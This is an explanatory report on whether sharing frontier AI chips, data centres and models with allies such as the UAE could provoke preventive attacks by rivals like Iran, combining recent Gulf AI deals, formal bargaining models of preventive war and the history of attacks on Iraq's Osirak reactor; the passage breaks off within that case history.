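# Could sharing frontier AI with allies provoke preventive attacks by their rivals?

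## What sharing frontier AI involves and what counts as a preventive attack

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the strongest of them, and the United States now shares some of this technology with friendly states. Sometimes it shares access to the models, and sometimes it shares compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run them. This technology can make a state richer and its armed forces more capable. Rivals who expect this may decide that fighting now is better than being weaker later. An attack made for that reason is called a preventive attack.

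The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a concrete example. In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such deployment outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran is just across the Gulf, and its missiles and drones have already damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in the war that began in February 2026.

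Whether Iran's strike counts as a preventive attack depends on why Iran launched it, and a state can have several different reasons for hitting a data centre.

### Supplier, recipient and two kinds of rival

The supplier is the state that provides the technology, together with its companies. In the Gulf, this is the United States, with firms such as the chip designer Nvidia and the model developer OpenAI. The recipient is the ally or client state that gets the technology. In this example, it is the UAE, whose national security adviser controls its main AI company, G42. A rival is a state that expects to be worse off once the recipient has the technology.

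Two sorts of state fit that last description, and they have different things to lose. One is the recipient's regional enemy, in this case Iran, which worries about what the UAE, or American forces there, might do with the computing power. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes in *If Compute is the New Oil* that countries could use chips meant for civilian purposes to jump-start military programmes.

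China, the supplier's great-power competitor, has little reason to fear the Emirati armed forces, but it loses ground when Gulf states build on American technology. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China as part of the deal. Yet China might also gain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warns that looser American controls could let Chinese users reach advanced chips remotely, through data centres in the Middle East. The same data centre could therefore threaten Iran and be useful to China, so anyone predicting how "rivals" will react has to specify which rival they mean.

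### When an attack counts as preventive

Suppose an Iranian missile destroys a data hall in Abu Dhabi. The wreckage looks the same whatever the motive.

Iran's leaders may have feared what the hall would make possible two years later. Perhaps they expected it to give the UAE better air defences or cyberweapons, and judged that acting later would be harder or bring greater losses. An attack made for that reason is preventive, whether it uses missiles, sabotage or cyberweapons, because its purpose is to stop a future shift in power. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. The UAE could promise never to use the technology against Iran, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had grown stronger, and Iran's leaders can foresee this. They would have to attack after the transfer becomes known and before the technology takes effect.

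Or they may have believed that an attack on Iran was days or hours away and that the hall would support it. Striking first for that reason would be a pre-emptive attack, a term people often use interchangeably with "preventive attack". A pre-emptive attacker thinks war is coming regardless and wants to strike first, whereas a preventive attacker could have kept the peace for the time being but attacks because of what it expects later.

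A third possibility is retaliation, which answers something the other side has already done. Just Security describes Iran's 2026 strikes on the Gulf monarchies as a response to American and Israeli attacks on Iran, intended to push the United States towards a ceasefire. An attacker with that aim chooses targets for the harm that hitting them will cause, and need not consider whether they will matter more in future.

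Finally, warring parties attack infrastructure because it is useful to the enemy now, rather than because it might shift the future balance of power. In 2019 drones struck two Saudi oil-processing plants and disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen at war with a Saudi-led coalition, claimed the attack. CSIS argues that data centres in the Gulf face the same risk as they become a central economic resource.

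Governments have mixed motives and misdescribe them, so the most useful test is whether the attack would have happened if no technology had been on its way. A preventive attacker should care most about capacity that does not work yet, strike before it does, and lose interest if the supplier cancels the transfer. A war already under way makes the test harder to apply, because a state that is already firing missiles can add a half-built data centre to its target list with little extra effort. Such an attack can be retaliatory in its timing and partly preventive in its choice of target.

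### Five forms of sharing

"Sharing AI" can mean anything from providing a login to handing over a full copy of a model. The table lists the main forms in order of how much control the supplier gives up. The last row covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer.

| Form | What the recipient gains | How fast | Can the supplier take it back? |
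|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Use of the model, on the supplier's terms | Days after approval | Yes, almost at once |
| Data centre on the recipient's soil, run by the supplier | Nearby computing power and investment | About two years of building | The service, yes; the buildings and machines, hardly |
| Chip exports | Computing power of its own | Months for licences, then building time | Only future shipments |
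| Joint development | Know-how | Years | No |
| Model weights | The model itself | As soon as it has chips to run it | No |

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly online access can end. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for all customers to comply. The order stretched export-control law to cover the mere use of a model, a step that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. A recipient that loses access still keeps whatever it did with the model beforehand, such as a power company's repairs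 to its software.

A supplier that runs a data centre abroad still controls who rents the machines and which models run on them, as Amazon does in Bahrain and the UAE. Gulf governments have proposed "digital embassies", in which foreign governments and companies would store data on servers in the Gulf under their own national law. These data centres are physically vulnerable because the host government and its enemies can reach the machines, which also hold a copy of the weights if they serve a frontier model. If a thief copies those weights, the case moves from the second row of the table to the fifth.

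A recipient of exported chips owns the hardware and can train its own models. The main restraint on it after delivery is the export licence. American licences can require security measures, reports, and limits on remote use by Chinese customers. The supplier cannot take back chips it has delivered, but it can stop the next shipment, which matters because chips become outdated quickly.

Joint development is the vaguest of the five. The joint statement that dozens of countries signed in June 2026 includes joint research and development and wider access to compute, according to MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact*. Partners have built more modest things together. G42, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated on TAMM, a platform through which residents of Abu Dhabi renew licences and use health services. That is much less ambitious than training a frontier model together,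 but engineers on any joint project gain knowledge that the supplier cannot take back.

Handing over model weights would be the most complete transfer. The announced terms of the Gulf deals cover chips, servers and buildings, but not weights.

Data centres and chips are the forms of sharing that give a rival both a target and the time to hit it, because they are slow to install, easy to see and fixed in place. The United States has chosen this kind of sharing in the Gulf. Online access puts nothing on the recipient's soil to bomb, and it begins so fast that a rival has hardly any time to act first. A copy of the weights is also out of a rival's reach once delivered. The order of the table therefore does not reflect how provocative each form is.

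### Where the sharing stood in late 2026

The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, Stargate UAE, is 1 gigawatt and costs about $30 billion. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete. That is 4% of the campus's planned total, about 19 months after the announcement. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average, according to Just Security, so a rival watching such a project has well over a year to decide how to respond. The war has since led Emirati planners to rethink where to put the remaining sites.

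Chips arrived more slowly than the speeches had suggested. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, with each allotment enough to fill a data centre of roughly 100 megawatts. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 in all. The approvals carried strict security and reporting conditions, and by July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42. Saudi Arabia's build-out continues. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes a Humain plan from October 2026 to install around 27,000 Nvidia processors in phases, with large deployments from mid-2027.

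The biggest change came in a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in print on 14 July. With it the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category of America's close allies in Europe and Asia. Just Security summed up the effect as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* objects to press accounts that describe the hardware as licence-free for the country as a whole, and the text of the rule bears the lawyers out. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced AI chips bound for the UAE still need a licence unless the buyer is on a list. The list has three parts:

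- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces
- G42 and a second Emirati AI company, Core42, whose approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the department gives further notice
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

The lawyers are right about the law, but the distinction can't reassure Iran much, because the buyers Iran has most reason to worry about are the ones on the list.

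The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The same decision lifts restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes. In return, the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in American data centres. A rival would see chips, drones and a wartime partnership arriving together, so if it attacked, an outside observer would struggle to say which of them had provoked it.

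The terms could still become stricter. Hancock reports that in November 2026 members of Congress from both parties were pressing to add chip-control measures to the annual defence bill. Saudi Arabia has no equivalent of the UAE's new status.

The State Department has built Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres, around these bilateral deals. Seven countries, including Israel, Japan and Qatar, signed the original declaration, and the UAE joined in January 2026. Saudi Arabia had not joined by then but had its own AI agreement with Washington, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that by June the members included India, Germany and the European Union. In November the United States and nine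 partners signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. It creates five working groups and, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Joining Pax Silica signals alignment with Washington but does not by itself give a country models or chips.

Allied access to the most sensitive models has been far less steady. In April 2026 OpenAI began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so that they could qualify for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened Mythos to 150 more organisations in 15 countries on 2 June. The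 European Union was offered access early that month but lost the offer within days, when the American order arrived. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models.

Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, could not rely on getting access to them before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with Britain before release but dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses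 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

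## Formal theory: when a coming transfer makes a rival prefer to fight now

Even if Iran expected American chips to make the UAE much stronger in two years, that alone would not be enough reason to attack now. A war would hurt both countries, so the UAE would have good reason to offer Iran something in exchange for not attacking, and Iran would have good reason to accept. Anyone who thinks a transfer could provoke an attack has to explain why the two governments would fail to reach that bargain.

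The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight when a bargain would leave both sides better off. If two states dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 10, each expects 40 from fighting. Any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. Fearon argued that rational governments miss such bargains for essentially two reasons. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff. The second is that one side could not be held to the bargain later, which can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything that matters. Fearon traces preventive war to this second reason, which he calls a commitment problem.

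### Why promises fail

In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state makes a demand in every period, and a declining state either gives in or fights. Once power has shifted, the rising state will demand as much as it can get without a war. Both governments can see this coming. The only concessions the declining state can count on are those it receives before the shift, and they may be too small to make up for a permanent loss. If so, it attacks. Fearon writes the condition as

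*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, *c* is the declining state's cost of fighting, and *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that states give to the future.

The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. Iran could therefore have a preventive motive if it thought a stronger UAE would drive a harder bargain in every later dispute, even if it never expected the UAE to attack. The motive doesn't depend on either side misreading the other's intentions. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders more willing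 to risk one.

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how large a shift in power must be to cause war. A state that is weak now but will be strong later can give its rival everything in dispute today, but it can credibly promise only the share of future benefits that it could not take by force once strong. If these together are worth less than what the rival could secure by fighting now, war follows. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the value the two sides save by not fighting.

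If states are patient and a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in the rising side's chance of winning is enough to cause one. The threshold falls to about 11 points if the war would destroy a tenth. Speed also matters, because a slow rise leaves time for further concessions.

Powell found the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

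### A model with a supplier, a recipient and a rival

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising state grows stronger on its own. When a supplier shares technology, the recipient's new strength comes from a third state, which can change the terms or cancel the transfer. The closest formal treatment is Benson and Smith's *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (2021), on why new military alliances so rarely provoke preventive war even though they can shift power a great deal. Their model covers alliances, so applying it to chips and data centres is an extension.

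The model has a supplier of protection, a recipient and a rival. The rival is the recipient's regional enemy, so in the Gulf it stands for Iran and not for China. It has a dispute with the recipient, and the supplier wants the same outcome as the recipient. Each period runs like this:

1. The supplier decides whether to offer the alliance, and the recipient decides whether to join. Both pay a cost for trying.
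2. If both go ahead, the alliance takes effect with chance *r*. If it does not, they can try again in the next period.
3. The recipient proposes a division of whatever is in dispute.
4. The rival, which has seen all of this, accepts the offer or goes to war. War ends the bargaining for good and stops an alliance that has not yet taken effect.

The chance *r* reflects everything that delays an alliance after the decision to form it, such as incompatible equipment or slow ratification. For a data centre, it would reflect licences, construction and power supply. A low *r* means a long window in which an attack could still stop the transfer. Once the alliance is in force, the allies would do better in a war and the rival would do worse, so the rival settles for less without fighting.

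Suppose the disputed issue is worth 1 in each period. If the rival fights before the transfer takes effect, it gets *w* per period from then on, net of the costs of war. If it fights afterwards, it gets only *w*′. The states weight the present period at 1 − *d* and all later periods together at *d*.

Suppose the rival waits for one period. The most the recipient can give it today is everything, which is worth 1. By the next period the transfer has taken effect with chance *r*, and the rival is down to *w*′. With chance 1 − *r* nothing has changed and it can still fight for *w*. Waiting is therefore worth at most

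(1 − *d*) + *d*[*r* × *w*′ + (1 − *r*) × *w*]

If *w* is larger than this, no offer can keep the peace. Rearranged, the rival attacks when

*d* × *r* × (*w* − *w*′) > (1 − *d*)(1 − *w*)

The left side of the inequality is what the rival expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is the most it can gain today by accepting an offer instead of fighting. The condition matches Benson and Smith's Propositions 1, 2 and 4. The inequality is reversed in Proposition 3 of their 2021 draft, as the explanation beneath it shows.

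Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 0.9 and the transfer cuts the rival's war payoff from 0.4 to 0.1. The right side is then 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the left side is 0.27 × *r*. The rival attacks if *r* is above about 0.22, that is, if it expects the transfer to take effect within about four and a half periods on average.

| Chance per period that the transfer takes effect (*r*) | Share the rival needs in each period to keep waiting | Chance of war if the allies go ahead |
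|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.08 (more than there is) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 (more than there is) | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.83 (more than there is) | 0.1 |

### Why the fastest transfers can be the safest

A faster transfer makes the rival want to attack more, as the middle column of the table shows. But the last column shows that above the threshold, the chance of war falls as *r* rises, because a fast transfer usually takes effect before the rival can act. War is most likely just above the threshold, where the rival has decided to fight and will probably get the opportunity. Benson and Smith offer this pattern as one reason why alliances seldom lead to preventive war.

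The result is less comforting for data centres, because it depends on who moves first. In the model, the allies make their attempt at the start of each period, and the rival can act only if the attempt fails. If the rival could move first, it would attack for certain whenever *r* was above the threshold. So the length of a period is best read as the time the rival needs to organise an attack.

A large data centre in the UAE takes roughly two years to build. If a transfer takes that long on average and each period is a year, *r*, the chance that the transfer takes effect in any one period, is 0.5, and so is the chance of war. But a government with missiles ready to fire can act within a month. With monthly periods and the same yearly weight on the future, *r* falls to about 0.04. The rival still prefers to attack, and the chance that it gets to do so rises to about 0.96. Online access to a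 model is at the safe end of the table, unlike a data centre under construction.

These are not forecasts, since nobody has measured *w* or *w*′ for Iran and the threshold is sensitive to the inputs. With yearly periods, the threshold is about 0.5 if *d* is 0.8 and about 0.1 if *d* is 0.95. A more patient rival is more dangerous because it cares more about the years after the transfer.

### Concessions, smaller transfers and slower ones

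Below the threshold, the recipient can avoid war by compensating the rival before the transfer takes effect. At *r* = 0.1, it gives the rival 0.67 in every period until then, well above the 0.4 the rival could get by fighting. Afterwards, the rival's share drops to 0.1. The compensation has to come in advance because the rival would not believe a promise of later compensation. Benson and Smith see this pattern in the German loans that helped win Soviet consent to a united Germany in NATO in 1990.

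The allies can also shrink the transfer. At *r* = 0.5, peace holds if the rival's war payoff falls by no more than about 0.13, instead of 0.3. For AI, this might mean sending fewer chips or reliably limiting their military use. A purely defensive purpose would not be enough. Benson and Smith point out that even a defensive alliance can provoke an attack, because it takes away the enemy's future chances to coerce. Computing power that only improved Emirati air defences would still reduce Iran's ability to coerce the UAE.

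Slowing the transfer can also prevent war, and this is often in the allies' own interest. Suppose each ally would get 0.4 from a war fought before the transfer, and ignore the cost of each attempt. At the threshold speed of *r* = 0.22, they keep the peace and can expect about 0.67. At a slightly higher speed, they can expect only about 0.51, because war becomes likely. Once *r* exceeds about 0.53, racing the rival serves the allies better than keeping the peace, even though the chance of war at that speed is still 47%.

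The allies may also disagree about the risk. Benson and Smith note that the ally with less to lose from war may prefer a more provocative pace. If a distant supplier would get 0.55 from a war and the recipient, whose cities are within range, only 0.2, then the supplier prefers racing at any speed *r* above 0.33 and the recipient only above 0.67, so they disagree at speeds in between. This matters in the Gulf because the supplier controls the export licences, but the recipient is the one within range of the missiles.

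Threatening the rival with a more damaging war does surprisingly little to prevent an attack. If the added damage lowers the rival's war payoff by 0.1 both before and after the transfer, the threshold rises only from 0.22 to 0.26. The rival would do worse by fighting now, but it would also be in a weaker position later, so the loss it wants to prevent is as large as before.

Pausing for a period does not help either once *r* is above the threshold. The rival attacks anyway because it expects the allies to start again in the next period, so the allies have a commitment problem of their own. Benson and Smith say in a footnote that, in some versions of the model, the parties can sustain an agreement to forgo the alliance if they expect punishment for breaking it.

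The worried state can also offer the other concessions to stop its programme. In later work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that such deals are most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. Late deals have to be more generous, so a government that expects one will turn down an early offer and carry on. If AI transfers work the same way, a recipient that hopes to win concessions for stopping has a reason to start building.

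### When an attack only buys time

The calculation so far assumes that war stops the transfer for good. This is reasonable for alliances, because states are reluctant to take on an ally already at war, but it fits technology transfers poorly. For example, Iran's strikes in 2026 did not stop American chips from going to the UAE.

Benson and Smith say their results hold even if an attack only reduces the benefits of the alliance or blocks it only some of the time. The temptation to attack does weaken, though. In the example with yearly periods, if an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the transfer and otherwise leaves the rival with 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.22 to about 0.56. If the chance of success is below 30%, no speed of transfer makes the attack worthwhile.

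The same reasoning applies to an attack that only delays the transfer. Holding up the two-year transfer by two years would not be worth a war to this rival, because it would lose more by fighting than it would gain from the extra time. The calculation changes again for strikes that bring the attacker few losses. War in the model is a destructive contest that happens once and settles the dispute, whereas a state can attack a building site with drones, return to bargaining and attack again later. A state already at war has even less reason to hold back, because it has no peaceful offer left to lose.

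A rival that can only delay a project must also choose when to attack. In Benson and Smith's model, *r* is the same in every period, so a rival that intends to attack does so at its first opportunity. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state with imperfect information about another's nuclear programme. Unless the two states reach a deal, the first waits until the programme seems close to success and then attacks.

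In Bas and Coe's model, a weapons programme has two stages and can produce a weapon only from the second. A rival watching the programme occasionally learns which stage it has reached. Bas and Coe show in an appendix that the rival grows more suspicious between these discoveries even if it hears nothing, because the programme has had more time to advance. If the programme has a 10% chance per period of moving to the second stage and a 20% chance per period of producing a weapon from there, then after a long silence the rival will put the chance that it has reached the second stage at about 44%. The estimate rises no further because a programme that had advanced long ago would probably have produced a weapon by now, and Bas and Coe assume that everyone would know. If the rival is willing to attack at a probability below 44%, it can start a war over a programme that is still in its first stage.

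Data-centre construction fits Bas and Coe's model better than one with a fixed *r*. A half-built data hall will not be running next week, so a rival loses little by waiting until the machines are about to start. It might also hope that the project fails on its own. But AI lacks the clear ending of Bas and Coe's model. A nuclear test shows that it is too late for a preventive attack, whereas no comparable event shows that a data centre has shifted the military balance, so a rival might go on believing that it still had time to act.

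Bas and Coe also warn that policies meant to prevent nuclear proliferation by delaying weapons programmes or monitoring them better can encourage it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* includes sabotage and the ability to launch preventive attacks among the measures that can backfire. One plausible reason is that a state's enemies are less alarmed by a slower programme and wait longer before attacking, which makes starting a programme less risky.

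### When the rival cannot be sure what is coming

In Benson and Smith's model, the rival always knows when its enemies are trying to form an alliance. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask what happens when a state can hide its military investments. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from unplanned economic growth. If everyone can see the decision, peace prevails in their model because the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. If the state can hide the decision, it may try to finish arming before its enemies find out. Its enemies know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

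This gives a reason to doubt that open transfers will lead to war. If a rival can see a provocative transfer coming and stop it in time, the supplier has no reason to begin. In Benson and Smith's model, the allies also act openly, but they go ahead because they have some chance of finishing before the rival stops them. Which model fits a data centre better depends on whether the rival's threat is credible and whether the supplier believes it.

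Multiplying *r* by the probability the rival assigns to the transfer being real accounts for doubt in the simplified condition. At *r* = 0.5, the rival in the worked example attacks if that probability is above about 44%, so it would be willing to bomb a target it thought was probably harmless. Much of what matters about AI is hidden from view. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show whether a bank or an air force is using the chips inside, or whether they hold a frontier model's weights.

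Uncertainty about the size of a shift in power can make preventive war less likely. The standard models assume that states know how much power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that they estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and revise those estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often than in the standard ones. This probably applies to AI even more than to tanks or aircraft, because forecasts of AI's military value vary so widely. An Iranian government that could not tell whether a data centre would cut its war payoff by 0.3 or by 0.03 would have a weaker case for attacking at once, and could learn more by waiting.

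### What the models leave to the evidence

These models show that, in principle, governments that understand each other perfectly, and would both be better off at peace, can still end up in a preventive war. In the models, a shift in power causes such a war only if it is large and fast compared with what the rising side can offer, and if an attack could stop it.

Formal models cannot supply values for the payoffs *w* and *w*′, which describe how well a state would do in a war that has not happened. For AI, these payoffs depend on technology that has no record in such wars. Analysts and simulations have produced some estimates of AI's effect on military power, but formal models are consistent with any of them. Whether *w*′ is higher or lower than *w* could even differ from one rival to another. If China, the supplier's great-power competitor, gained more than it lost from data centres in the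 Gulf, its *w*′ would be higher than its *w* and it would have no reason to attack.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, which can hide domestic causes of war. In one of Powell's examples, both states, taken as units, prefer peace, but the faction governing one of them goes to war because fighting improves its chance of staying in power. Fearon also accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics matter in real wars. A strike on a data centre could result from either and still look like the preventive attack the models describe.

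Benson and Smith support their theory with a few cases, including China's shelling of Quemoy in 1954, which many scholars regard as a failed attempt to block an American alliance with Taiwan. Because these cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, they can show that the mechanism sometimes operates, but not how often. Benson and Smith call for data on when alliances took effect, since they expect the danger to fall between the decision to form an alliance and that date. For technology transfers, the timing of attacks would also help show which model fits better. Attacks should come soon after a transfer becomes known if Benson and Smith's model is right, but only when the project is nearly ready if Bas and Coe's is closer.

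## Case histories: attacks on nuclear plants built with foreign help

Nuclear history allows a rough check on these predictions about timing. Several countries have acquired nuclear plants with foreign help while an enemy expected them to build a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. In Iraq, Syria and Iran, the targets included reactors that foreigners had designed or were helping to build.

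A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in uranium inside a running reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which usually comes from centrifuges. A research reactor gives its owner a small amount of plutonium and considerable experience, so outsiders can't tell from the purchase alone why the owner wants it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries buy civilian reactors if they accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

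### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to sell one, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor, soon known as Osirak, and a smaller companion. The political scientist Dan Reiter explains in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Osirak was a poor producer of plutonium because reactors of its kind have few neutrons to spare for making it. Italy supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians could separate plutonium from irradiated uranium.

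In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly described the purchase as a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon, though he acknowledged that this was not its declared purpose.

The fuel was a separate worry because France had promised uranium enriched to 93%, which is suitable for a bomb. French engineers then developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to about 7% and useless as the core of a weapon. France tried to supply Caramel instead, but Iraq refused. Caramel was not yet commercially available, so in 1980 France shipped about 12 kilograms of the original fuel.

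Estimates of how close this brought Iraq to a bomb varied widely. Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made in a year if Iraq evaded inspection. The last column of the table shows how long Iraq would have needed to accumulate 5 kilograms at each estimated rate. That amount is enough only for a very sophisticated design, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to gather 5 kg |
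|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, late 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

The CIA thought that a "blanket" of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms, but that the French or the IAEA would notice it. Shortly after the attack, the US Congressional Research Service estimated that a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. A bomb also requires more than plutonium, and by 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not fully solved several other design problems.

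Israelis disagreed among themselves too. The head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, expected Iraq to need five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon and argued for continuing to look for a non-military solution. Prime Minister Menachem Begin acted on a worst-case estimate of one or two years.

### Why inspections did not reassure Israel

Secretly making plutonium at Osirak would have been very difficult. According to Reiter, getting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, each rod about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. Iraq would also have had to rearrange the core, shut the reactor down and falsify the records. French technicians were on site continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored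 the pool between visits. Cheating would also have used extra fuel, which only France supplied.

In July 1980 a French official told American diplomats that, as a further precaution, France was irradiating the uranium before shipping it, which made it unusable in a weapon. According to the American cable, quoted in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021), the Iraqis did not know about some of the French measures, so France could not publicize them without informing Iraq. Nobody has established whether Israel knew, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, an American research group, reprinted in *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (Shafaq News, 2021).

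The best record of Begin's thinking is *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis 1981), a cable that Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, sent two days after the raid. It reviews a year of conversations. In July 1980 Begin asked President Carter to do everything possible to stop further uranium shipments. In August Lewis delivered a reply that American officials had worked hard to make reassuring. Begin remained suspicious of French motives and ended the discussion by saying, "Israel does not intend to rely on promises."

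That sentence is close to a definition of a commitment problem, and it helps explain why more facts would not have settled the matter. In December, Lewis told Begin that American and Israeli experts basically agreed on how far Iraq had got and differed only slightly on when it could explode a device. Despite this agreement, only the United States was prepared to live with the risk.

Safeguards also had gaps. After Iran bombed the site in September 1980, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for several months, saying the plant was unsafe. Reiter says some French technicians stayed and could still reach the uranium. Lewis told Begin in December that the technicians left in the Baghdad area had no access to the uranium at that time, although they believed nobody had tampered with it. Israel was being asked to trust the safeguards during months when inspectors could not enter the site, although the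 IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

Inspectors can also report only on the present. An Israeli government that believed every inspection report could still fear that Iraq would one day expel the inspectors and use what it had learned. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, gives this fear some support. In her account, Iraq wanted the know-how from Osirak in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor that nobody inspected, and did not mean to make weapons plutonium at Osirak itself.

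### Sabotage, a killing and two air raids

The first attack on Osirak took place in France in April 1979, when explosions damaged the reactor cores as they awaited shipment. Reiter places the explosions near Toulouse, but Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* and other accounts place them at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the Mediterranean coast. All these accounts hold Israel responsible, as does the National Security Archive. The attribution is therefore fairly firm, though part of Reiter's evidence comes from the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, whose reliability several people who knew the programme have attacked.

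In June 1980 somebody killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian scientist working on the Iraqi programme, in a Paris hotel. The National Security Archive states that Israel assassinated a leading scientist on the programme that year. Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been behind el-Mashad's murder and those of two Iraqi engineers. Israel's responsibility for the killing is plausible but less well established than its responsibility for the sabotage.

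Neither act stopped the project. France repaired the damage and delivered the reactor, and its technicians secured the right to inspect the site until 1989. If the sabotage had any lasting effect, it was probably to tighten French supervision.

Iran attacked next, on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq had invaded. Two Iranian F-4 jets bombed the nuclear centre, but Fields cites a CIA report that they hit only secondary buildings. The raid still frightened away the French and Italian technicians for several months, and the reactor made no progress without them. The day before the raid, Lewis had cabled that Israel seemed tempted to strike under cover of the war. He later concluded that Israel had planned a raid and shelved it when Iran struck first.

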